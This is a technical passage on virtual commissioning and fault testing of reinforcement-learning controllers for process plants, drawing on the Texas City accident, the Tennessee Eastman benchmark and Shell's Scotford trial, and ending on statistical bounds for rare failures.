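On the plant, a learned controller receives readings over a network from the distributed control system (DCS) and sends its outputs back the same way. Separate code checks those outputs and can take control away from the controller. A controller that did well in training can fail here because someone swapped two signals or an output arrived 40 seconds late. Virtual commissioning can find such faults early by running the plant's real control software against a simulated plant.

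### What is real and what is simulated

Engineers usually start with everything simulated and replace one part after another. For the butadiene column, the steps would be:

| Test | Learned controller | DCS code (limits, fallback, alarms) | Control hardware and network | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Training version | Simplified copy | None | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | Version for the plant | Real code on an emulator | Emulated on ordinary computers | Simulated |
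| Hardware-in-the-loop | Version for the plant | Real code | Real | Simulated |
| Tests on site | Version for the plant | Real code | Real | Real |

An emulator is a program that imitates the control hardware closely enough to run its code unchanged.

*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on engine controllers, defines model-in-the-loop tests as tests in which both the controller and the plant are virtual. These tests are fast and cheap, and most RL training takes this form. They show whether the controller makes good decisions, but they are only a preliminary to virtual commissioning because they don't run any of the plant's own control software.

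Software-in-the-loop tests add that software. *Virtual Commissioning of a Large LNG Plant* (Krause, 2007), written by the emulator's developer, describes an early large example at the gas liquefaction plant in Hammerfest, Norway. The plant had 18 control units with more than 10,000 connections to the process. One server emulated all 18, using the original source code of their functions, and operators worked with the real screens. The emulator left out network delays and the rules for which task an overloaded control unit runs first, so tests on it could not reveal late readings or overloads.

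Finding those faults requires hardware-in-the-loop tests. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), a Siemens PLC (programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that runs control programs in short repeated cycles) used a form of model predictive control (MPC) to control a plant simulated on a PC. The PLC's real computing times and communication delays affected the simulated plant. The PLC spread each optimisation over several cycles to leave time for its other work, so a new control move could take several cycles to appear, a delay that a test on a fast office computer would not have shown.

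Authors use these names differently. *Development and Validation of Digital Twin Behavioural Model for Virtual Commissioning* (2025) calls testing a real control system against a virtual plant "mixed" virtual commissioning. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned control of data-centre cooling, uses hardware-in-the-loop to mean tests on a physical rig, which it plans between simulator training and shadow mode. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor which parts of the test setup will be real.

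### Fitting the tests into FAT and SAT

The supplier normally leads the factory acceptance test (FAT), and the plant's owner leads the site acceptance test (SAT). The 2024 edition of IEC's standard also describes an optional factory integration test, which checks that the merged subsystems work together, and a site integration test, which does the same at the plant. These two integration tests matter most for a learned controller on its own server, because many of its possible faults are in the connection to the DCS.

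A sensible order is to finish the model-in-the-loop tests before the FAT, run the software-in-the-loop tests as part of it, and use the real hardware at the factory integration test. Some of that hardware may not be at the factory. Two ABB engineers, Hoernicke and Hansson (2015), explain in *Emulation to the rescue* that suppliers regularly send field devices straight to the site to save money. Emulators can replace the missing devices, but at the time many projects didn't use them because they took too much effort to configure.

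The SAT then has to cover whatever the factory tests left out. Mavtech Global's *Factory acceptance testing with system simulators*, by an engineer who has built several such systems, lists common surprises. The range configured in the control system may not match the instrument, an on-off signal may have the opposite normal position to the one assumed, or a card may expect a different voltage. A simulator won't reveal these mistakes if it is built on the same wrong assumptions as the control system.

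Under the IEC standard, the team records each problem on a punch list with its correction, the person responsible and the completion date. This works well for problems such as a wrong signal range. But if the correction is to retrain the controller, its responses may change under all operating conditions, so repeating only the failed test is not enough.

### The Dutch drinking-water experiment

A detailed process model takes a lot of work to build, and these tests may not need one. Schumann, Hoyer and Premier, in *Simulation for Virtual Commissioning*, cite an estimate that a full simulator for training operators costs 0.5–1% of the investment in the plant. They consider a much simpler model sufficient for debugging control functions, as long as it behaves correctly at the control system's inputs and outputs. Hoernicke and Hansson likewise consider lightweight models usually accurate enough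 for a FAT.

*The use of process simulation models in virtual commissioning*, by Worm, Kelderman and colleagues, describes how the Dutch water company PWN tested this. PWN had a practical reason to care, since software changes had caused 1.7% of its urgent alarms in 2010. The software in the experiment controlled water softening at the Wim Mensink plant in Wijk aan Zee. In this process, water flows up through a bed of grains, and caustic soda makes the hardness crystallise on them. The grains grow into pellets, which the plant discharges and replaces.

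A programmer who took no further part put 13 errors into a modified version of the software. Two teams, each made up of a programmer, a software designer and an operation supervisor, then tested it at the same time. Both used the same emulated control system. One team's emulator exchanged 93 signals in real time with models of water flow and water quality. The other team had 20 simple relations, such as one between a pump's speed and its flow, and on-screen sliders for setting some values by hand.

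The design team had already found eight of the 13 errors in its unit test, where programmers check each piece of software separately, before the software reached the two teams. The team with full models found one more, an unrealistically high maximum for the hardness measurement. The team with simple relations found a different one, an old signal code in an alarm display. Nobody found the other three, which were in parts of the software that the modification had not touched and that the team with simple relations had decided not to test.

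The teams had 78 test items in common:

| Result | Full process models | Simple relations |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 74 | 61 |
| Wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Not possible to test | 1 (1%) | 13 (17%) |

Eleven of the 13 impossible items concerned pellet discharge, and the other two concerned grain dosing. Most involved effects that the simple relations left out, such as the bed of grains sinking when the flow falls.

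Worm and colleagues expected the full models to reveal more errors, but concluded that the results did not support this. They report a p-value of 0.21 for the difference between good and wrong items. A standard chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.54, but neither value is evidence of a real difference.

Their explanation is that the software mostly responded when a value crossed a threshold. For example, if a program closes a valve when a tank reaches 90%, a tester can check this by moving a slider from 89% to 91%, regardless of whether the real tank would have taken 12 or 14 minutes to fill that far. Water treatment is also slow enough that it rarely needs a response within minutes. Worm and colleagues expect exact behaviour to matter more where pressure changes need a direct response, as in a distribution network. They also note that testing the additional items that the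 full models made testable revealed more about the simulation than about the control software.

The trial was too small to settle the question even for ordinary software. Each team found one planted error, and one error more or fewer would have changed the ranking. The teams also had different members and tested different amounts of software, so the models were not the only difference between them. Worm and colleagues noticed that the supervisors' personal approaches affected the results.

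A learned controller may have no thresholds at all. A neural network's output can change with every small change in its readings, and that output changes the next readings. A slider is a poor tool for testing this, because if a tester raises a column's level while the flows and temperatures stay the same, the network receives a combination of readings that the plant might never produce. Testing the network's decisions therefore requires a simulator in which all the readings change together, validated as described earlier. The range checks, timers and switch to the fallback are conventional software with thresholds, so simple relations between simulated readings may well be enough to test them.

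### Evidence that virtual commissioning saves time

Worm and colleagues cite several older savings figures. The best documented comes from an experiment by Zäh, Wünsch and colleagues, in *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006). Thirty developers wrote and commissioned the control software for a can press with virtual commissioning, and another 30 did so without it. The press had 10 actuators and 17 sensors, and the task took two and a half hours on average.

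*Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (Wünsch, 2008) reports that the virtually tested software met 84% of the requirements when work on the real press began, compared with 37% for the other group's software. Commissioning the real press took 75% less time, but the whole task took only 15% less, a little over 20 minutes, because much of the work had moved to an earlier stage. The figures exclude the time needed to build a model of the press, because the developers received a finished one.

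The Hammerfest project is often summed up by the more than 500 problems it found. According to Krause, these were found while checking start-up and operating procedures, many of which were for new processes, and not all of them were software errors. The project was not compared with a similar plant commissioned in the usual way, so the count shows that the simulator was useful there, but not how much time or money it saved.

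There is still little good evidence on savings from virtual commissioning. *Development and Validation of Digital Twin Behavioural Model for Virtual Commissioning* describes the reported benefits as often anecdotal or limited to particular projects. Nascimento, Gonzaga and colleagues (2025), in *A technological roadmap for virtual commissioning application in industrial plants*, studied oil and gas projects through a literature review and expert panels, methods that can identify obstacles but can't measure savings. In the industry survey *Virtual Commissioning and the use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing*, just over half the respondents used virtual commissioning, and most of those used it rarely or occasionally.

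There is better recent evidence that a simulated plant catches faults that simpler checks miss. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, had six language models write PLC programs for 100 simulated tasks with motors, conveyors and grippers. Varying the starting states, equipment response times and external signals gave 473 cases. Among the cases whose programs passed a first check of their format and their inputs and outputs, 31% to 88% then failed the task or broke a safety rule on the simulated plant, depending on the language model.

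One program closed a gripper, waited a fixed time and raised the lift. The commands were in the right order, but when the gripper was slow, the lift went up without the workpiece. The simulator revealed this fault although it modelled only response times and positions, not contact forces. That fits the Dutch result quite well. For this kind of software, the simulated plant has to respond to commands, but its physics can be rough.

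Another program passed a formal check but could not finish its task, because it waited for confirmation that the next machine had received the workpiece before letting go of it. The check missed this fault because its rules contained the same misunderstanding. Something similar can happen when the team that trains a learned controller also writes its tests, so a plant engineer should write at least some of those tests.

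The high failure rates don't apply to ordinary projects, because the language models wrote each program in one attempt without seeing test results, and the tasks came from factory automation rather than process plants.

### Signal faults that a learned controller has to survive

The faults below concern the data and the connections. Upsets in the process itself, such as a lost feed, need separate scenarios. Testing four faults on each of ten inputs takes 40 runs. At half an hour each, the runs take 20 hours on real hardware, which has to run in real time.

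*Missing and frozen signals.* Some software replaces a missing reading with zero, and a network could respond as if the column were empty. The tester should remove each signal for 30 seconds, which the controller should tolerate, and then for more than two minutes, which should trigger the column's fallback. A frozen sensor is harder to notice because it keeps sending a plausible value, so the two-minute timer never starts.

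*Drifting signals.* If the level sensor drifts until it reads 3 points low, the controller will hold the real level at 53% while the operator's screen shows a steady 50%. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research on heating and cooling systems in which control loops masked sensor faults in this way. The tester therefore has to judge the result by the simulator's true level, which the controller never receives. A 3-point error would be acceptable on this column, but the same drift might not be in a sensor that normally reads close to a shutdown limit.

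The column's limits would not catch swapped valve outputs. The steam valve may be 30–60% open and the bottom valve 20–70%, so every opening permitted for the steam valve is also permitted for the bottom valve. The tester has to change one output at a time and watch which simulated valve moves, then do the same for each input.

The installed controller may use different units or scales from those used in training. Networks usually receive readings scaled to a common range, and *From Data to Valves* scales the inputs of its heating controller by fixed physical ranges. If training used 0–100 °C for a temperature, 60 °C became 0.6. If the installed version uses 0–150 °C, the network receives 0.4 instead, which in training meant 40 °C. Both values are within limits, so no alarm sounds. A simple test is to send a few hundred recorded sets of readings through both versions and require the same valve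 positions to within, say, 0.01 points. The heating project requires proof of such consistency before it adds a forecast to the controller's inputs.

*Late answers.* In the earlier example of a delayed control loop, a gain of 1 per minute was stable as long as the delay stayed below 1.57 minutes. With a process delay of 1 minute, another 40 seconds in the network and computer would make the loop unstable. The test should measure the time from reading to valve command when the system is busy. It should also deliver an old answer after a newer one and check that the DCS discards the old one.

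*A lost network or a stopped program.* *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a "heartbeat" service in a steel project that constantly reads and writes one value on the data server to check the connection. The DCS must monitor this value too, because a stopped program can't report that it has stopped. A separate heartbeat service may keep running after the control calculation has hung, so it is safer to increase the value only when the controller has computed a new move. The column's example criteria include a trigger for missing measurements but none for missing controller outputs, so the team would have to add one.

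A valve command can also be lost before it reaches the valve. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* points out that this does lasting harm if a controller learns while it runs, because the controller records the effect of a move that never happened. The researchers read each setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. On the column, the tester can block one command and check that the log marks it as not carried out.

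*Values outside the training range.* Feed at 106% of design is easy to detect because it breaks a written limit. A new combination of individually normal readings, such as high feed with very little steam, is harder to detect. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity networks, an RL program estimates its own uncertainty, and a conventional optimiser takes over when that estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using known critical states. With 200 such states and an allowed miss rate of 5%, at least 190 must trigger the fallback. This guarantees nothing about critical states unlike those 200, so the tester should include some that the developers did not use.

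### A test script for a frozen level sensor

This script tests several parts of the column's fallback in one run. The numbers are illustrative and follow the earlier acceptance criteria. The column starts with its level at 50%, feed at 80% of design and the bottom valve 40% open. As in the earlier example, raising the feed to 100% requires the valve to open another 15 points, and each point it falls short raises the level by 0.1 points a minute. The fallback is a PID loop with K = 2, Tᵢ = 10 minutes and no derivative term.

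| Time | Step | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Freeze level sensor A at 50% and raise the feed to 100% | Both changes appear in the log | Either is missing |
| By 1 min 40 s | The two level sensors differ by more than 2 points | The PID loop has taken over and the alarm sounds | The learned controller is still in control |
| At takeover | Compare valve positions just before and after | Bottom valve moves at most 1 point, steam valve holds | Either valve moves further |
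| Up to 20 min | Follow the true level | Peak below 60%, back below 55% by the end | Either limit missed |
| 60 min | Restore sensor A | The learned controller stays off | It restarts by itself |
| 65 min | The operator restarts it | First move at most 1 point per valve | A larger move |

The level rises by 1.5 points a minute at first, so the sensors should disagree by 2 points after about 80 seconds. The script allows another 20 seconds for the software to respond. The PID loop should then limit the peak to about 56%.

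A jump at takeover usually comes from the integral part of the PID loop. If the loop kept adding up errors while it was not in use, and the learned controller held the level one point high for five hours, S in the PID formula given earlier would be 300 and S/Tᵢ would be 30. With b at 45% and a present error of 2 points, the loop's output would be 45 + 2 × (2 + 30) = 109%, and the valve would open fully. To prevent this, the software has to reset S at takeover so that the formula gives the valve's present position. If the valve is at 40%, S/Tᵢ has to be −4.5, since 45 + 2 × (2 − 4.5) = 40%.

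Switching back to the learned controller can fail in a different way. By then the PID loop has opened the bottom valve to 55%. If the speed limit still measures changes from the learned controller's last command of 40%, it will allow a new command of 41% as a one-point move, and the valve will close by 14 points. The limit has to measure changes from the valve's actual position.

The script may also show that the PID loop reads the frozen sensor. In that case the loop takes over on time and without a jump, but does nothing, because its reading stays at 50%. The real level reaches the shutdown limit of 85% about 23 minutes after the feed change. The controller's own limit at 70% doesn't prevent this, because it only switches control to the fallback, which is already running.

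An engineer might fix this by letting the PID loop use the higher of the two readings. The script would then pass, but a fall in feed from 100% to 80% would still cause a shutdown. The real level would drop, the frozen sensor would give the higher reading, and the column would reach the lower shutdown limit of 15% after another 23 minutes. The team should run the script for both a rise and a fall in feed, with each sensor frozen in turn.

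## Building test scenarios for rare plant upsets

The frozen-sensor script changes one signal and one flow while the column keeps working normally. In a serious upset, the column may fill with liquid, lose its steam, or boil so hard that its trays stop separating anything. Most evidence about such upsets has to come from simulators, which represent these conditions worst. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is a good example because several research teams have tried to simulate the hours before it.

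### The overfilled tower at Texas City

Operators were restarting a 52 m distillation column after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they pumped in feed for about three hours while no product left the bottom. The column's level transmitter covered only a short span within the lowest 2.7 m.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
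|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the instrument worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, its reading depended only on the liquid's density, which dropped as the furnace heated the liquid. At 1:14 pm, liquid poured into the pipe at the top of the tower and the relief valves opened. Six minutes later the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

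An automatic level loop with a setpoint of 50% would have opened the bottom valve at all of these readings. The start-up procedure called for a level of 50%, but operators usually kept more liquid in the tower because the level tended to drop sharply during start-up. A learned controller that also reacts to trends could have responded to the falling reading as if the tower were draining. An ordinary simulator wouldn't have prepared the controller for this, because the simulator calculates the reading from the true level and holds it at 100% once the level passes the top of the range.

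### Three reconstructions without a column model

In *Increasing the Understanding of the BP Texas City Refinery Accident*, Manca, Brambilla and Villa (2011) modelled the distillation column as a simple tank with the same free volume, since no distillation was taking place. They calculated a liquid level of 42.4 m at 1 pm, or 47.4 m after allowing for heating and some vaporisation. This was still below the top of the column, so they had to add a model of vapour bubbles.

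Around 1 pm on the day of the Texas City accident, hot liquid leaving the bottom of the column began to heat the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The feed's warming rate rose from 8.5 °C an hour to 7.5 °C a minute. Part of the feed boiled, and the bubbles pushed up the cold liquid above. The same amount of vapour takes up more room as small bubbles because they rise more slowly, and bubble size depends on the size of the holes in the trays. *Dynamic simulation of the BP Texas City refinery accident*, a later paper by Manca and Brambilla, concludes that holes smaller than 8 mm could have caused the overflow. Its model produced no overflow with 10.5 mm holes. By the standard formula, bubble diameter grows with the cube root of hole diameter, so 8 mm and 10.5 mm holes produce bubbles that differ in diameter by only about 9%. A simulator built for testing controllers would normally have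 no reason to include hole size.

The relief valves led to a 270 m pipe, where some of the liquid turned to vapour. Manca and Brambilla treated the mixture as a single fluid whose liquid and vapour move together and stay in equilibrium. They could not explain how the drum at the end of the pipe filled and overflowed with this model and the starting conditions they used.

In *Dynamic Simulation of Chemical Processes and Operational Scenarios*, Manenti, D'Adamo and colleagues also modelled the tower as a drum, using the commercial process simulator DYNSIM. Their simulated drum filled to the full 52 m without a separate bubble model, after they raised the feed setpoint in steps. Two models can therefore reproduce the same overfilling for different reasons, so matching the recorded level does not show which explanation is right.

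A third team, Isimite and Rubini, in *Dynamic simulation of Texas City Refinery explosion for safety studies*, used a tank model in another commercial program, partly because the conditions lay outside the range of the program's tray formulas. Their simulated level reached 47.9 m at 1:12 pm, close to the CSB's figure of 48 m at 1:04 pm. They doubt that more exact models of the accident would improve safety much, and would rather see the effort go into making protective equipment work. That is persuasive for accident prevention in general, but a team training a controller has an extra reason to want an accurate model, because errors in the model will affect what the controller learns.

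### Why simulators are weakest in upsets

The most obvious problem is a lack of records. Meta had a winter storm to replay, but a plant that trips twice a year has ten trips on record after five years, each with a different starting point and different operator responses. Some upsets are common enough to supply plenty of data. An article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes a column that ran almost constantly near or beyond the point of flooding, where liquid backs up on the trays. An RL controller trained on a simulator raised the column's throughput by 2%.

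Many formulas also stop being valid. Engineers calculate pressure drops, separation and heat transfer with correlations, which are formulas fitted to experiments over a limited range. A tray correlation assumes that vapour bubbles up through a shallow layer of liquid, which is no longer true when the tray floods. Valve formulas usually make the flow proportional to the square root of the pressure drop. If a pump stops and the downstream pressure rises above the upstream pressure, the pressure drop becomes negative and has no real square root. A simple simulator may then set the flow to zero, even though hot liquid is running backwards through a leaking check valve in the real plant.

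Reactions that release heat are especially sensitive to extrapolation. Their rate rises with temperature roughly as

k = k₀ × exp(−θ/T)

where T is the absolute temperature and θ measures how strongly the reaction responds to it. Suppose the true θ is 10,000 K, the simulator uses 9,000 K, and the two rates agree at the normal temperature of 400 K. At 410 K the simulator's rate is 6% too low, which an engineer could easily miss. At 450 K it is 24% too low. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases still more heat, so a controller trained on this simulator would learn that it has more time to increase the cooling than it really has.

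Simulators normally model equipment as intact. A leaking reboiler tube is a flow path that isn't on the drawings, so it won't occur in any training run unless someone adds it to the model. Simulated instruments also give correct readings unless someone programs in a fault.

Random fault generators usually treat failures as independent. If each of two level alarms fails in 1 start-up in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together in 1 start-up in 10,000. But if the alarms fail only when someone skips the alarm checks, which happens in 1 start-up in 50, and each then independently has an even chance of failing, both fail together in 1 start-up in 200. That is 50 times as often, although each alarm still fails in 1 start-up in 100.

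Something similar happened at Texas City, where supervisors postponed repairing the level transmitter and one stopped the alarm checks, both because the maintenance schedule left too little time. The backup level alarm never sounded. Barozzi, Melchiore and colleagues (2023) later ran a systematic hazard study of the tower in *Integrating Recursive Operability Analysis with Different Risk Assessment Methods*. They put the chance of flooding at about 2.4 in 100,000 a year and did not identify a total overfill as a critical accident. The study covered normal distillation, but company data cited by the CSB showed that incidents were ten times more likely during start-up. Barozzi and colleagues say the accident was so hard to foresee because several protections were lost together.

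### The Tennessee Eastman fault list

Researchers often test fault detection and control on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Eastman Chemical Company released in 1993. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) is one of many recent papers that use it. The plant makes two liquid products from four gases in a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. It has 41 measurements and 11 variables that a controller can change. *SensorSCAN* (2022), a paper on fault diagnosis, notes that the reactions release heat and the plant is unstable without control.

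The program simulates a fault by changing one of its inputs or parameters at a chosen time and then calculating the effects. *SensorSCAN* groups the original 20 faults by type, and *Process monitoring based on orthogonal locality preserving projection with maximum likelihood estimation* (2020) includes a 21st.

| Fault | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | A sudden step, such as warmer cooling water or the loss of feed A |
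| 8–12 | More random variation, for example in feed composition |
| 13 | The reaction rates drift slowly |
| 14–15 | A valve sticks |
| 16–20 | Unknown |
| 21 | A valve stays in one position |

This is a useful starting list for testing a controller because it includes slow, fast and mechanical faults, but none of the faults with a known cause is a false measurement. The standard data sets also introduce only one fault at a time, in a plant that is already running, so they cover neither start-up nor failures that share a cause.

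Researchers sometimes select simulation runs in a way that can leave out the ones that matter most to a controller's owner. In *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023), each fault starts after 30 hours, at magnitudes such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The researchers kept the 100 strongest runs of each fault that "terminate successfully". This gives every example the same length, which suits teaching a program to recognise faults, but it excludes the runs that end early, which are the failures in a controller test. With a loss of feed A, for example, the simulation can run for only 7 hours, according to *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults* (2024).

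Many studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) explains that these faults do not observably change the averages or variation of the data. However, those data come from a plant under its existing control scheme. Fault 15 is a sticking valve, which might badly affect a learned controller that moves the valve more often, so a controller test should include all three faults. The test also has to run the simulation with the new controller connected, rather than just replay recorded data.

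### Operator training simulators

Many large plants already have an operator training simulator for practising upsets, which combines a dynamic model of the plant with a copy of its control system and screens. PSE-Lab's *Technical considerations on Operator Training Simulation (OTS)* (2017), teaching material from the Polytechnic University of Milan, describes how an instructor triggers malfunctions and overrides instrument signals while a trainee tries to keep the plant stable. Fertilizer Daily's *Experiences with Operator Training Simulator at Nobian’s chlorine production plant* (2023) describes a simulator that can apply faults to sensors, actuators, pipes and equipment. Engineers can therefore test a controller against false readings, which the Tennessee Eastman list lacks.

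The accuracy of these simulators varies a lot. *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants* (Cuypers, Boelen and Logist, 2025) describes how the chemical company BASF uses detailed simulators for large plants, typically with more than 5,000 signals, and cheaper ones for plants with 1,000 to 2,000. The cheaper ones may simplify valve behaviour and reaction rates, and they typically can't simulate a start-up. For an existing plant, engineers compare the model with plant data, section by section. For a plant still under construction, they can compare it only with steady-state design calculations, which contain no upsets. BASF typically updates its simulators once or twice a year, so a simulator can also be out of date at the time of a test.

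PSE-Lab says that operators often can't tell a detailed simulator from the real plant. That is good evidence that the simulator is realistic in conditions operators know, but weaker evidence for rare upsets, such as a column filling to the top, because few operators have seen one.

A good simulator can be accurate enough to test the response to a serious disturbance. Engineers at BASF's steam cracker in Antwerp, the largest and most complex plant on the site, wrote an emergency sequence that moves about 150 setpoints, valves and other variables to bring the plant to a safe, stable state without a full trip. They tested it on the training simulator before installing it. Cuypers and colleagues report that the sequence has since run a couple of times on the real plant and worked as expected. This was a fairly favourable case, however, because the sequence steers the plant towards calm conditions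 and engineers can read every step in advance.

### Shell's glycol column

Shell tried a learned controller on this kind of problem at its Scotford site in Canada, where one column separates monoethylene glycol from heavier glycols. When an upset elsewhere cuts off the feed, operators put the column into total reflux, in which it keeps boiling but all the condensed vapour returns to the column instead of leaving as product. If they let the column cool, restarting takes much longer.

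*AI Driven Autonomous Plant Operation for Shell Scotford* (Dalawampu, Thomerson and Smith, 2023) describes an RL agent that received nine measurements, including three liquid levels and the steam pressure. It could adjust the steam valve and two flows. Its goals were to keep the levels between 40% and 60%, hold the reflux at 60% of normal flow while waiting, and raise it to 100% for the restart. It also had to keep the pressure in the vacuum system below 35 kPa and make only small changes to the steam valve.

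The agent trained on many parallel copies of a reduced simulation of the column. The training varied the starting levels, the weather and the return of the feed, and added disturbances to the steam, boiler feedwater and vacuum systems. The team then tested the agent on a light version of the operator training simulator in 27 cases: 18 upsets, 3 trips, 2 start-ups and 4 normal runs. The named cases include an air leak into the vacuum column, water in the feed, a dip in the steam supply and the loss of liquid from the bottom, but no false instrument reading.

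AVEVA's summary of the talk, *AI-driven autonomous plant operation for Shell Scotford*, describes performance as highly satisfactory "in the majority of cases". AVEVA supplied the simulation software. A majority of 27 cases is 14 or more, which could mean all nine trips, start-ups and normal runs but only five of the 18 upsets. The actual result may have been much better, but the phrase doesn't identify which cases went badly, or whether the agent let a level drift to 65% or emptied a vessel. An owner would need both facts, because one emptied vessel can cost more than many small improvements save. The team's chart has a category for results that need improvement, and an experienced operator who helped with the tests praised the agent "in areas that it did well".

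The comparison with operators also has a weakness, because the operators' benchmark runs came from the full training simulator on site, while the agent ran on the light version. The team also used plant records and operators' experience as benchmarks, and reports that the agent used about 59% less steam than a baseline drawn from experts' performance and historical data. If the simulated column loses less heat than the real one, part of that saving comes from the simulator.

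According to the AVEVA datasheet, the company's simulator is the current version of DYNSIM, the product line that Manenti and colleagues used for Texas City. This connection is a reason to ask how the model behaves once a level goes above 100%, and how far the agent's training relied on results in that range. It doesn't cast doubt on the model in total reflux, where the trays still work normally.

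### A procedure for writing scenarios

1. **Collect upsets from several sources.** A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) lists what could follow from deviations such as "no flow" or "more temperature" in each part of the plant. Incident reports should include those from similar plants. In the alarm log, the best places to look are sudden bursts of alarms and times when operators switched a loop to manual. Operators can add near misses that nobody wrote down.

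2. **Turn each upset into numbers.** "Steam failure" could mean many things. "Steam pressure falls by 60% over 90 seconds and returns after 20 minutes" is something that an engineer can simulate and repeat.

3. **Combine faults that could share a cause.** Two valves may use the same air supply, two sensors the same pipe connection, and several instruments the same overdue maintenance. Pairs like these should come before random ones, though software can also search for damaging combinations automatically.

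4. **Add a wrong measurement.** Each important upset should run once with truthful instruments and again with a reading that is frozen or moving in the wrong direction. At least one run should have two sensors that agree on a wrong value.

5. **Vary the timing and size.** Isimite and Rubini repeated their Texas City simulation with all four furnace burners lit from 10 am, instead of two at first and two more later. The feed vaporised completely at 12:30 pm, 40 minutes earlier than before, while the liquid level rose less. A person guessing the effect of more heat might well have expected a higher level.

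6. **Write down how far to trust the model.** Before running the scenario, the team should name the point beyond which the simulator's results no longer count, and the reason. It should also state the expected outcome. In some upsets no controller can keep the plant running, and the right result is a clean handover or a shutdown.

For the butadiene column, the result might look like this. The details are illustrative.

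| Scenario | Source | Change in the simulator | Trust the results until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump trips | Two trips in the archive | Feed falls to zero in 10 seconds | The end of the run, since replays of both trips matched well |
| Instrument air fails | Hazard study | Both valves close within 30 seconds | The pressure falls far enough for flow to reverse |
| Both level sensors stay at 50% because their shared connection is blocked | An operator's memory | Freeze both, then raise the feed from 80% to 100% | The true level reaches the lowest tray |
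| Steam valve sticks at 60% | Alarm log | Ignore all further steam commands | Vapour flow comes close to flooding the trays |
| Reboiler tube leaks | Incident at a similar plant | Add a small flow of water to the column | The first few minutes, and then only for the direction of change |

The blocked connection makes the two level sensors agree, so the fallback never takes over. If the controller relies on the level alone, the column reaches the shutdown limit in about 23 minutes, as in the frozen-sensor script. If the controller has instead learned to open the valve when the feed rises, and opens it to within 1 point of the correct position, the level rises by only 0.1 points a minute and takes almost six hours to reach the limit. That controller would pass a half-hour test, so this scenario has to run for most of a shift. The team should also check that the shutdown system's own level sensor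 doesn't use the same blocked connection.

The last column of the table can also help set the operating envelope. If the simulator becomes unreliable when a process column is close to flooding, the learned controller should hand over control before the process column reaches that point.

### Can training cover every scenario?

Some descriptions of simulators and learned controllers suggest that they can cover every operating condition. According to PSE-Lab, operators can experience "virtually every type of operating condition" on a training simulator. A plant specialist at Scotford said the team had prepared the agent for "every conceivable upset condition", spending weeks on each. The Finnish research institute VTT proposes "exhaustive simulations" to teach a program how to run a plant under normal and fault conditions. In *The Self-Driving Plant*, a presentation for AVEVA, Chappell (2026)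 looks ahead to consistent optimisation "under all operational situations" and automatic recovery from the unexpected.

Even a short fault list produces too many combinations to run. Suppose each of the 20 original Tennessee Eastman faults can occur at four magnitudes. That gives 80 single faults, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 groups of three. If each later fault can start at any of ten times after the first, there are 30,400 pairs and about 7.3 million groups of three, even if the order of the faults is fixed. The controller in the PTQ article trained on hundreds of thousands of simulations. That many runs could cover the pairs but only a small share of the groups of three.

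A controller may not need to see every combination of upsets, since operators cope with situations they have never met and a neural network can interpolate between similar cases. This argument is reasonable when the new situation is a mixture of familiar ones and the simulator has the physics right. It doesn't cover a leak that the simulator cannot represent, or an accident that nobody put on the list. Barozzi and colleagues' study of Texas City had this gap, even though it was done years after the explosion and the investigation reports were available.

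In a post, the chip company NVIDIA describes an RL agent, trained on AVEVA's simulator, that stabilised a simulated distillation column twice as fast as a manual operator after large changes in feed. A modest claim like this can be valuable because it is specific enough for an owner to ask to see the result repeated. The post also says the system can be "trained, tested, and proven entirely off-line", yet it lists pilots with energy companies as the next step. Training and testing can happen offline, but proving that the agent works on a plant requires evidence from the plant.

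To test a vendor's claim of complete coverage, an owner can ask the vendor to fill the simulated column past the top of the level sensor's range, keep heating the liquid, and show what the sensor reads. If the reading stays at 100%, the training has left out at least the false signal that the operators at Texas City saw.

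## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

A controller that handles every listed scenario can still fail in one that nobody listed, so the owner also needs an estimate of how often the controller will fail overall. Trouble-free running is the most direct evidence, but the owner needs a great deal of it to show that a failure is rare.

### The bound for trouble-free running

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely. Split a period of T hours into n short steps. The chance of a failure in any one step is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the steps get shorter. Setting this chance to 5% gives

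e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If the true rate were above 3/T, fewer than one trial in twenty would be free of failures. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the rate.

The learned controller at ENEOS Materials ran for 840 hours in early 2022 without a manual takeover. That rules out only takeover rates above one in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. A controller that needed a takeover once a fortnight on average would still have had an 8% chance of running that long without one. According to Control Global, the controller has since run for more than four years without model-related problems, which rules out rates above about one in 16 months. That limit is slightly too favourable, because the four years include plant shutdowns, and "model-related problems" may not cover every takeover.

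### The figure in IEC 61511

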